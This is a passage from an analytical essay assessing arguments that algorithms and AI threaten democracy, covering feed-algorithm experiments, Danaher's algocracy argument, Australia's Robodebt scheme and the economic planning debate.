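Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) later used a browser extension to save the Google results pages shown to volunteers during the American election seasons of 2018 and 2020. Nature published a revised version of their preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, in 2023. The published analysis covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

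The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. They compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats. In 2020 the gap was 0.037 in the results Google showed them, which is comparable to the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times. It was 0.096 in the results they clicked and 0.134 in all the news sites they visited. That last gap is comparable to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The pattern was the same in 2018.

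Robertson and colleagues conclude that partisans read different news more because of their own choices than because of Google's ranking. This is good evidence against the filter bubble, the idea that algorithms trap people among opinions they already hold. Earlier audits reviewed in *Novelty in News Search* also suggest that fears of filter bubbles in search are overstated.

The audit does not test premise 3, because if Google had favoured one party equally in everyone's results, the gap between Republicans and Democrats would still have been close to zero. *Novelty in News Search* also mentions some evidence that Google's results lean modestly to the left. The lean need not be deliberate, or even political. The scores depend on who shares a site, and mainstream national outlets tend to score slightly left of zero, so a ranking that favoured large newspapers for the quality of their reporting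 could look left-wing on this scale.

### Removing the algorithm from Facebook and Instagram

Social media platforms can test a feed's effects more directly, by changing it for some users and not for others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics do this during the American election of 2020. For three months, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed of randomly chosen volunteers with a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

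In a related experiment, hiding reshared posts reduced political news in the feed without any detectable effect on opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which did not measurably change attitudes either.

Critics have questioned how far these results can be trusted as evidence about Facebook in normal times. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of its data, though he did not accuse them of poor work. In a later letter to Science, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had changed its algorithm during the experiment as part of emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The people who kept the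 algorithmic feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

Another limitation is that the experiment changed the feeds of only some users. If Facebook abolished its algorithm for everyone, politicians and publishers would no longer have a reason to write posts that the algorithm rewards. In the experiment, they kept writing such posts because their other readers still had algorithmic feeds, so users with chronological feeds still read posts written for the algorithm.

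All the volunteers had used the platforms before the experiment began, so it measured what happened when the algorithm was switched off, not what had happened when they first started using it.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. X already let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, so the researchers could pay people to use either one without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2023, when Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months but had not yet endorsed Donald Trump. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the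 chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties did not change measurably.

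People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less likely to share Republican priorities. This half of the experiment had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the other half, so an effect as large as that of switching the algorithm on, but in the opposite direction, would probably have shown up.

#### How the accounts people follow may explain the difference

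Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The algorithm showed posts with far more likes and replies. It also showed more conservative posts (17.1% of the feed instead of 14.6%), slightly more liberal posts, and more posts by political activists. News organisations' share was 11.3% instead of 26.7%.

People who like a post from an account they don't follow can start following it. At the end, 11.7% of participants who had switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found that if the first group went back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never left it.

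So the algorithm can continue to affect what people see after they turn it off. Suppose it shows a user posts by an activist who writes about crime every day, and she follows him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everything from the accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues think this also helps to explain the result on Facebook and Instagram. People in that experiment may already have connected with friends, pages and accounts that the algorithm had helped them find, and switching to a chronological feed did not remove those connections.

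Given this explanation, the Meta result does not prove that feed algorithms have no political influence. But nobody has shown that the explanation is correct for Facebook, where many people mostly follow friends and family. To test this, an experiment would have to switch on Facebook's algorithm for people who had not been using it, and hardly any such people exist.

The evidence from X also has limits. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they admit that the groups might also differ in ways they could not observe, such as how much control people like to have. The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,206 participants, the true change in policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. This change seems to come from Republicans and independents,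 while Democrats' views hardly moved, so the algorithm may have strengthened some people's leanings more than it converted their opponents.

The shift towards conservative positions doesn't show that Musk intended it. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to posts that attract attention, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place. On another platform, or in another country, the same kind of algorithm might push people to the left.

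### Changing a feed with a political aim

If the shift on X was a by-product, it shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that its owner can choose which ones. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, come closer to testing this. During the 2024 American election campaign, they gave more than 1,200 X users a browser extension that used an AI model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up in some users' feeds and down in others'. Seeing fewer made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

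The ordinary algorithm in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had no measurable effect on feelings toward the other party in seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts likely to affect those feelings, which may be why they found an effect in ten days. They worked without X's cooperation and could only reorder posts that X had already selected, while X could also add or remove posts and continue for years. But two points out of 100 is a small effect, and liking the other party slightly less is a much smaller change than voting differently.

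Chatbots can also change political opinions, but they do it by arguing rather than by ranking. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In a British study of nearly 77,000 people, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), the way developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than giving it personal information about the user did. This is some evidence against Harari's idea that a manipulator's power comes from knowing the particular voter. The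 methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Unlike a ranking, a chatbot can answer objections, but a ranking can influence people who would never knowingly listen to a political argument from a machine. A search engine that generates answers could do some of both.

### Whether an owner could decide an election

The evidence clearly supports the weak version of premise 3. Rankings change some opinions, most of all when people know little about the subject, and the effects appear in real feeds as well as in laboratories. There is also good evidence that an owner could push opinions in a chosen direction, since outside researchers have done so by ordering search results and by rearranging a feed, with less data, fewer users and less time than an owner would have.

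An owner's power to decide elections is much less certain. Nobody has measured a change in actual votes caused by a search ranking. The nearest experiment, in India, found a shift of 3.6 points in what people said minutes after searching, and the experiment on X found no change in party allegiance after seven weeks. A shift of a few thousand votes can decide a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537. But a television advertisement or heavy rain on election day can also decide such a race, and few people would say that an advertiser therefore controls the country. To rely on a ranking, an owner would have to know in advance which elections would be that close and hope that other influences on voters didn't cancel the effect.

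Ordinary users can't be expected to notice if an owner biases a ranking, since most participants in the search experiments did not. Researchers have a better chance of detecting it. Robertson and colleagues recorded what Google showed real people, and Gauthier and colleagues measured the political slant of X's feed without the company's permission. Epstein and Robertson object that a search engine could show biased results only to undecided voters who seem easy to influence, while showing regulators a neutral page. A panel of a few hundred volunteers might well miss such targeting. But targeting fewer people limits how many votes the owner can gain, and the company's own engineers would still know about it.

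Harari wrote that democratic politics becomes a puppet show once somebody can manipulate people's feelings reliably, cheaply and at scale. A company that owns a large ranking system can already influence people cheaply and at scale. Judging by the experiments, it can't yet do so reliably, because the effects are mostly small, differ between groups and may fade. Premise 3 is therefore true if steering means making some opinions somewhat more common, which is a good deal of power for one company, but unproven if it means getting voters to choose whatever the owner wants.

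## Whether decisions made by algorithms can be legitimate in a liberal state

Even if nobody can steer an election, the government that wins it may leave many of its decisions to software. A tax agency can use software to choose whose accounts to inspect, and a benefits office can use it to calculate who owes money back. The state can take money from people who disagree with its calculations, whereas nobody has to accept Google's choice of the best vacuum cleaner. Political philosophers call the right to exercise this kind of power legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without engaging with that philosophy.

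Among critics, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) does address legitimacy, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in public decisions. An agency could become algocratic by degrees, without machines seizing power. A tax agency's software might suggest people to audit when an official asks, search the data constantly and issue recommendations that officials can override, or act without any official at all.

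Danaher thinks a procedure's legitimacy depends on both its results and how it treats people. If only results counted, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. If only fair treatment counted, a respectful procedure would be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

### Estlund's argument about rule by experts

Danaher models his argument on one by the American philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most. Estlund opposes epistocracy, but he shows how someone who judges governments by their results might have to accept it:

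1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and a procedure's legitimacy should depend on these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes are good.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore legitimacy favours rule by a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund answers that people must also be able to accept the justification for a procedure, in terms they can understand. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because she is an expert. Darwall similarly says that a client need not obey her financial adviser even if the advice is good. The elite may also be unable to explain their decisions to others, or even to themselves, since experts often know more than they can put into words.

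This answer also applies to Harari's argument. Even if software could identify people's interests better than they could, someone would still have to show why that expertise should give it authority over them.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. A government may adopt them for good reasons, because they are faster or more accurate than officials, and find later that nobody can follow its decisions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

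1. Legitimate public decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a kettle may end up beside a novel. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots their route. Danaher fears that courts and government agencies could become like this, with officials who know what a system is for but can't work without it.

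Danaher thinks that a state can coerce people and still respect them as equals only if they can examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though they need not understand every line of code. On his view, it isn't enough for a taxpayer to know that the software picks likely tax evaders. This demand is reasonable, because a taxpayer who knows only that the software is usually right can't point out that it has wrongly counted a gift from her parents as undeclared income.

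Danaher sees three obstacles to governments using only software that people can understand. Companies guard their trade secrets, and agencies fear that tax evaders would exploit published rules. Machine learning systems develop rules that their programmers may be unable to explain. Programs also interact with other programs, so someone who understood each one might still not understand the result.

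#### Why he rejects the obvious remedies

Danaher doesn't want governments to give up the software. It could help an understaffed tax agency find evaders it would otherwise miss, and the recovered taxes would pay for public services. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation may protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, although programmers can build biases into software as well.

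He therefore looks for ways to keep both the software and human participation. The most familiar is human review, which European data protection law already required for some automated decisions when he wrote. But the reviewer may not understand the system either. If only a few specialists do, citizens and judges have to trust them, and epistocracy replaces algocracy as the threat.

Citizens could record officials, as some campaigners for transparency suggest, but a recording wouldn't help them understand an algorithm. They could use their own AI assistants to explain the state's software, but Danaher objects that most people couldn't build such an assistant and would have to trust whoever did. The experiments on AI advice support his worry, since people accepted most of an assistant's wrong answers. He also considers drugs or implants that improve thinking. These might narrow the gap between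 experts and everyone else, but they wouldn't help with a system too complex for any human.

Danaher concludes that the best hope may be to combine human review with improved human abilities, but he is not optimistic that those abilities will improve in time. His pessimism depends on treating opaque machine learning as the typical case. Many government programs apply rules that a person could write on a sheet of paper, and review by an ordinary official or judge is much more promising for those.

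### Whether opacity is what makes a decision illegitimate

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a London School of Economics paper, Volkov (2025) shares the intuition that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate but thinks Danaher oversimplifies the reason. He argues that opacity removes legitimacy only because it leads to further violations of duties and of the public's rights. If a minister won't say why she closed a hospital, for example, she fails in her duty to explain herself, and voters can't judge whether to keep her. An algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the same sense, so it can't violate them by being opaque. Volkov concludes that philosophers need a new explanation of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate.

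His argument is strongest for an algorithm that governs alone. At present, governments use software within agencies run by people, and those people keep their duties. If the head of a tax agency buys a program to conduct audits, she still has a duty to explain them, and she may have broken that duty by buying a program that nobody can explain.

#### Human officials are opaque too

Hardly anyone could explain how human officials decide on interest rates or planning applications. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every decision, no modern government would be legitimate. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, draws on evidence about what voters and policymakers can be expected to know. He thinks the threat Danaher describes has troubling implications for social justice, but he also thinks governments have good reasons to use algorithms to support their decisions.

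Danaher replies that deference to experts is a compromise people have got used to and should overcome if they can. He later accepted that the difference between the old opacity and the new is not absolute. *Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017) points out that sociologists since Max Weber have described bureaucracy as machine-like, with divided tasks and specialised roles. The paper treats algorithmic government as different largely in degree, though the degree matters because software works so much faster and on a larger scale.

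If decisions by officials are opaque too, an algorithm's opacity isn't enough to condemn it. An official can give reasons that aren't her real ones, and a program may at least treat identical cases identically. A fairer test is which system gives people wronged by the state a better chance of discovering the mistake and getting it corrected, and Australia's Robodebt scheme failed it badly.

### How Robodebt created false debts

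Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their earnings. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of how it worked by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.

The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the totals their employers had given the tax office. If the figures didn't match, the Department of Human Services told the person to go online and explain. If she didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the average as her actual income. It recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the average was above the amount she could earn without losing any benefit.

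But Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claimed no benefits. From January to June she studied, received a student benefit and correctly reported that she earned nothing. The tax year runs from July to June, so the software would divide A$26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

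Suppose also that the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight. The software would then calculate the debt as follows:

overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300

total debt = 13 × 300 = A$3,900

With the 10% penalty the scheme could add, the department would demand A$4,290 from someone who owed nothing. Averaging gives the correct total for her yearly income but assigns half of it to months when she had none.

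The amounts are invented, but the pattern matches that of Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence that she worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study. It also reports, from its writer's analysis of government data for the Royal Commission, that such errors were predictable. Fewer than 3% of people with earnings who received youth payments had a stable income throughout the year, and the share among those on parenting payments was only 5–10%.

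#### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked her employers when they had paid her. Officers sometimes averaged income, often after the person agreed that the result was accurate.

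Under Robodebt, the department no longer made these inquiries before demanding an explanation. The person had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its staff used to review in a year.

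Many people never answered, some because they had moved and others because they thought their dealings with the benefits office were long over. In trials in 2015, only about 40% made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

#### What the Royal Commission found

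The department's managers could have known from the start that averaging was legally doubtful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that it might not be lawful. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

Several institutions could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme was raising accurate debts, after officials had given him an untrue explanation of the lawyers' warning. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average couldn't prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.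 In 2018 a law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised.

The government gave way in 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court and its own chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told it that an average alone couldn't establish a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

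### Whether software or officials held the authority

Officials and ministers had decided what the software would count as evidence, so they had practical authority over the people who received these letters and exercised it through a program. To a recipient, the software may still have seemed to be in charge, because perhaps no official had looked at the calculation that produced her debt, and the department could take the money from her benefits or her tax refund.

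The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual programme as the first version of Robodebt. In that version, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. Averaging income was therefore a policy before it was fully automated. The software allowed the government to apply the policy to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officers who might have noticed that someone was a student.

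The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister. The Australian Government, by then run by the other main party, said that former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility" for the scheme.

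The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials' ability to resist from within, because people with different judgments can slow down the use of power. Robodebt partly supports this. An experienced officer with time to read a file might have refused to send an absurd demand, but software could not refuse. Yet lawyers and tribunal members did object, and senior officials ignored or concealed their objections. Keeping humans in the process would have given some protection, but only if senior officials had been required to listen to them.

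Robodebt is weaker evidence for Danaher's view that opacity is very hard to cure. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that it was "not technically an AI system", and a schoolchild could have followed its central calculation. People couldn't understand their debts because the department hadn't explained how it calculated them. A short explanation in each letter would have let many recipients see the mistake. The secrecy did harm by depriving people of a fair chance to contest debts they didn't owe, which fits Volkov's claim about human government.

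The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, plain-language explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. These remedies would work well for a simple calculation like Robodebt's, which divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. If a machine learning system combined thousands of signals, a benefit recipient might learn very little from the published algorithm, and Danaher's worry would remain.

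### Whether elections and markets would lose their point

Robodebt ended after its victims went to court, where they could show that the department was wrong about their income. Harari imagines software that is usually right, even about what people want. According to premise 4, elections and markets then lose their purpose, because they rely on people who know what they want and choose for themselves.

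One defence of elections doesn't require voters to know their own minds well. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that democracy's advantage is that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. The political scientist Adam Przeworski made a similar case in 1999, arguing that parties that lose an election have a reason to accept defeat if they expect a chance to win a later one, so elections can keep the peace even when voters choose badly.

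Better knowledge of people's interests would not replace this function. Suppose that software could measure every citizen's interests perfectly, and its results showed that 70% would gain if the government closed a tax loophole used by the ministers' friends. The ministers would have excellent information, but it would not give them any more reason to act, as the threat of losing office does.

The software also could not settle conflicts of interest just by identifying them. It might correctly predict that a new runway would get one woman a job and ruin her neighbour's sleep. Somebody would still have to decide how much the neighbour's sleep should count against the woman's job, and an election gives them an equal say in who decides.

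The defence of markets is similar. Market prices reflect what people are willing to give up and, as Friedrich Hayek argued, combine knowledge that no single person has. Shoppers don't need deep self-knowledge for prices to do this. If an assistant faithfully chooses a vacuum cleaner for a shopper, manufacturers still learn from her purchase that a household like hers wants a quiet machine. She can also return the machine if she hates it.

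#### When many voters follow the same advice

Elections may also serve to pool what many people know, and relying on software could undermine this even if nobody intended it. The Condorcet jury theorem shows why. Suppose that one of two candidates is better, and that each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55% chance of recognising this. The majority will then choose the better candidate more than 99.9% of the time, because most mistakes cancel out. If all the voters instead follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time, each is more likely to choose the better candidate, but the majority will do so only 80% of the time.

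Real voters aren't independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other, and often no candidate is better for everyone. The first figure therefore greatly overstates how well ordinary elections work. But the example shows that advice can be good for each voter and still make the election less useful. It also suggests that people could remedy this by consulting different advisers.

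#### Preferences made by the people they are meant to check

The defence of elections as a way to remove rulers has a more serious weakness. It requires voters' opinion of the government to come from somewhere other than the government, though it doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. If a president controlled the software voters used to judge whether he had governed well, his re-election would be poor evidence that they consented to his rule. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* treats the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, as raising this kind of problem about what a democratic process needs before its result can justify anyone's power.

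Markets have the same weakness. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers would prefer a quiet vacuum cleaner and 40 a powerful one, but all of them use an assistant owned by the company that makes the powerful one. If the assistant persuades 30 of the 60 to switch, 70 shoppers buy the powerful model and 30 buy a quiet one. Those sales reflect the company's influence as well as the shoppers' preferences, but other manufacturers may treat them as evidence of what shoppers want and stop making quiet machines.

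Parents, churches, advertisers and party newspapers have long shaped what people want, so elections and markets can't require preferences that nobody has influenced. Elections and markets do need enough of that influence to come from rivals of the government or company being judged. How much is enough depends on how large the influence is. If a friendly platform could add three percentage points to a governing party's vote in a two-party race, a party with 40% support would still lose, but one with 48% would win. Voters could still remove a very unpopular government, but elections would be a weaker check on a moderately unpopular one.

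Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that elections and markets become pointless once software knows people better than they know themselves. It is much more plausible if the software's owner is also the ruler or seller whom people are supposed to judge, and if people have no other source of advice. The danger then comes from the owner's control over what people want, and would exist even if the software understood them no better than a good salesman.

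## Whether AI makes centralised rule more efficient

A ruler who controls what people want could stay popular while governing badly. Premise 5 is that AI makes it more efficient to process information centrally than to disperse the work. If so, dictators could also succeed by governing better than democracies do. Harari thinks this is possible because AI could handle the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet officials, and because machine learning benefits from pooled data.

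He also mentions two things that only machines can do. If the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, it can't immediately update every human doctor, but it could update billions of AI doctors in a split second. Two self-driving cars that meet at a junction could act as parts of one algorithm, so they would be less likely to collide than two drivers who misread each other. These are good reasons to connect machines but not to have a dictator, since a health service in a democracy could update its AI doctors just as quickly.

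Premise 5 is also a comparison, so it could be false even if AI helps dictators. Suppose that a planned economy produces 50 units of goods per person and a market economy 100, and that AI raises these figures to 70 and 130. The planned economy has grown by 40% and the market economy by 30%, yet the gap has widened from 50 units to 60. To overtake democracies, dictators would need to gain much more from AI than all the companies, scientists and officials who make separate decisions in a democracy.

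### The planning debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central office could run an economy. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that socialist planners could not work out what anything cost to produce. He accepted that people would still trade consumer goods. If the state handed out cigars and cigarettes, smokers would swap them, and one cigar might turn out to be worth five cigarettes. But the state would own every mine and machine and never sell them, so they would have no prices.

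Mises gave the example of choosing between using a river to generate electricity, extending a coal mine and getting more energy out of raw coal. The projects need different amounts of steel, cement and labour over many years. In a market economy, an engineer can add up each project's costs in money and compare them. Planners without prices would know the quantities, but they couldn't tell whether ten tonnes of steel were a greater sacrifice than fifty tonnes of cement. Mises admitted that money leaves some things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks might spoil.

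The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises this method. Imagine that the planning board prices steel at 20 a tonne. Factories ask for 900 tonnes, but the mills offer only 700, so the board raises the price. At 30, factories ask for 750 tonnes and the mills offer 850, so the board lowers it. If both amounts change steadily with the price, the board will eventually settle near 27, where both are 800 tonnes.

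By the 1960s Lange thought computers had made this procedure look old-fashioned. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations for all the prices in less than a second, while markets react slowly and go through booms and slumps. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what happened in the market.

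Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school, had meanwhile moved the argument away from computing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if someone had all the relevant information, finding the best plan would be purely a problem of logic. But nobody has it all, because it is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics can't carry this kind of knowledge to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that such knowledge is also often tacit, meaning people can't fully put it into words, and that a planner who managed to collect it might react too late.

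Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and a company that makes cans uses less of it or switches to another material. Its manager doesn't need to know why tin has become scarce. Companies that make the substitute then face higher demand and adjust, and almost none of the people involved know what started it.

Hayek accepted that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though not knowledge of particular times and places. This exception covers Harari's best example, a central database of DNA and medical records. A government could therefore gain a lead in genetics from pooled data and still be bad at tasks that depend on local knowledge, such as filling ships. It wouldn't have to be a dictatorship either, since Denmark, a democracy, has kept national health registers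 covering its whole population for decades.

### Computing a plan, getting the data and choosing the goal

A planner has to compute a good plan, obtain truthful data, and pursue a goal that serves the population. AI and faster computers help most with the first of these. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper in favour of planning with quantities of goods instead of prices, says that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue.

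Computing the best plan for a whole economy could still take too long, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explained in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Ordinary computers could already solve a planning problem with about 12 million variables in a few minutes. But the time needed grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes 1,000³·⁵, or about 30 billion, times as long. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years. A planner could easily need billions of variables if bread in one town today counted separately from bread in another town tomorrow. An approximate plan would take far less time, though, and might be good enough.

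AI also helps with some of the data Hayek thought planners couldn't use. The statisticians he described had to lump unlike things together, but a machine learning system can use a separate record for every crate in a warehouse. It can also learn some tacit knowledge from examples, such as how to recognise ripe tomatoes from photographs without a description of ripeness. It can't learn what nobody has recorded, such as a shipper's hunch that a particular captain would take a late cargo as a favour.

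*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* expects machine learning, combined with people's own predictions, to forecast demand as long as consumption changes relatively slowly. This condition is a large concession to Hayek, who thought economic problems arise only when something changes. A model trained on last year's sales might accurately predict how much bread a town will eat next week, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether people want a product that nobody has made yet.

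In a market, companies find out whether people will buy a product by trying to sell it, and many of them fail. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central and dispersed planning in a computer experiment, but acknowledges that it does not yet test both on the same discovery problem. The experiment allocates goods using fixed production recipes, the kind of problem where a central computer should do best.

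Amazon already uses software to plan the movement of millions of products, and supporters of planning could cite this in reply. But Amazon can see what other shops charge and loses customers if its plans are bad. A central planner who had replaced those shops would lose that information. The economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi treat Hayek's market process as an algorithm whose usefulness depends on competition, the surrounding institutions and the kind of knowledge involved, so his argument doesn't prove that governments should leave markets alone.

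AI helps least with choosing a goal. Software may find the most efficient way to meet a target, but someone has to choose the target. Both sides of the planning debate have tended to set this problem aside. Mises treated the question of how planners would represent the community's will as secondary, and *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* leaves democracy outside its scope. A comparison of dictatorship and democracy has to address the problem, because a dictator may care more about staying in power than about making people richer. If he gave a ministry to a loyal but incompetent friend, better data about its failures wouldn't give him a reason to dismiss the friend.

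### How fear spoils a dictator's data

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can seriously undermine autocratic regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*. They think AI makes democracies more divided and gives autocrats a false impression that everybody agrees with them. Although the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC, they reject the idea that AI is simply a race that the country with the most data will win.

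The objection is that frightened people hide what they think. Suppose that 40% of citizens support a ruler and that half of the rest say they do out of fear. A survey will then put his support at 70%. The margin of error would be about 0.09 percentage points with a million respondents and about 0.003 points with a billion, but both results would be 30 points too high. Extra records reduce random error, so Harari is right that a billion are better than a million, but they don't correct the bias that fear creates.

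Officials also have reasons to hide information, so a central government may not receive the reports that its software could process quickly. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. According to a March 2020 New York Times investigation, hospitals in Wuhan instead deferred to local health officials, who held back information about the first Covid cases because they didn't want to pass on bad news.

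*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a theoretical paper about dictatorship, describes how this can get worse. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence. This makes a serious mistake more likely, and better-informed subordinates then have no chance to stop it. In this model, even a rational dictator can end up in an information bubble.

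Machine learning may add to the problem when models are trained on the results of earlier repression. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police system in Xinjiang, a region in western China, drew officers' attention to people who used a lot of electricity or often avoided their front door. If officers detain these people and record them as threats, a model trained on those records will associate avoiding the front door with danger. The police chief will then see thousands of cases that appear to confirm his suspicion. A ruler can make the same mistake if he judges public opinion by which posts are popular after telling platforms what their recommendation algorithms may promote, as China's government does. Those posts will be popular partly because of his instructions.

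Censorship also affects AI models. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained the same kind of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more negative words, and this affected how programs built on it rated news headlines. An official who used such a program to gauge public opinion of democracy would get results partly shaped by censorship.

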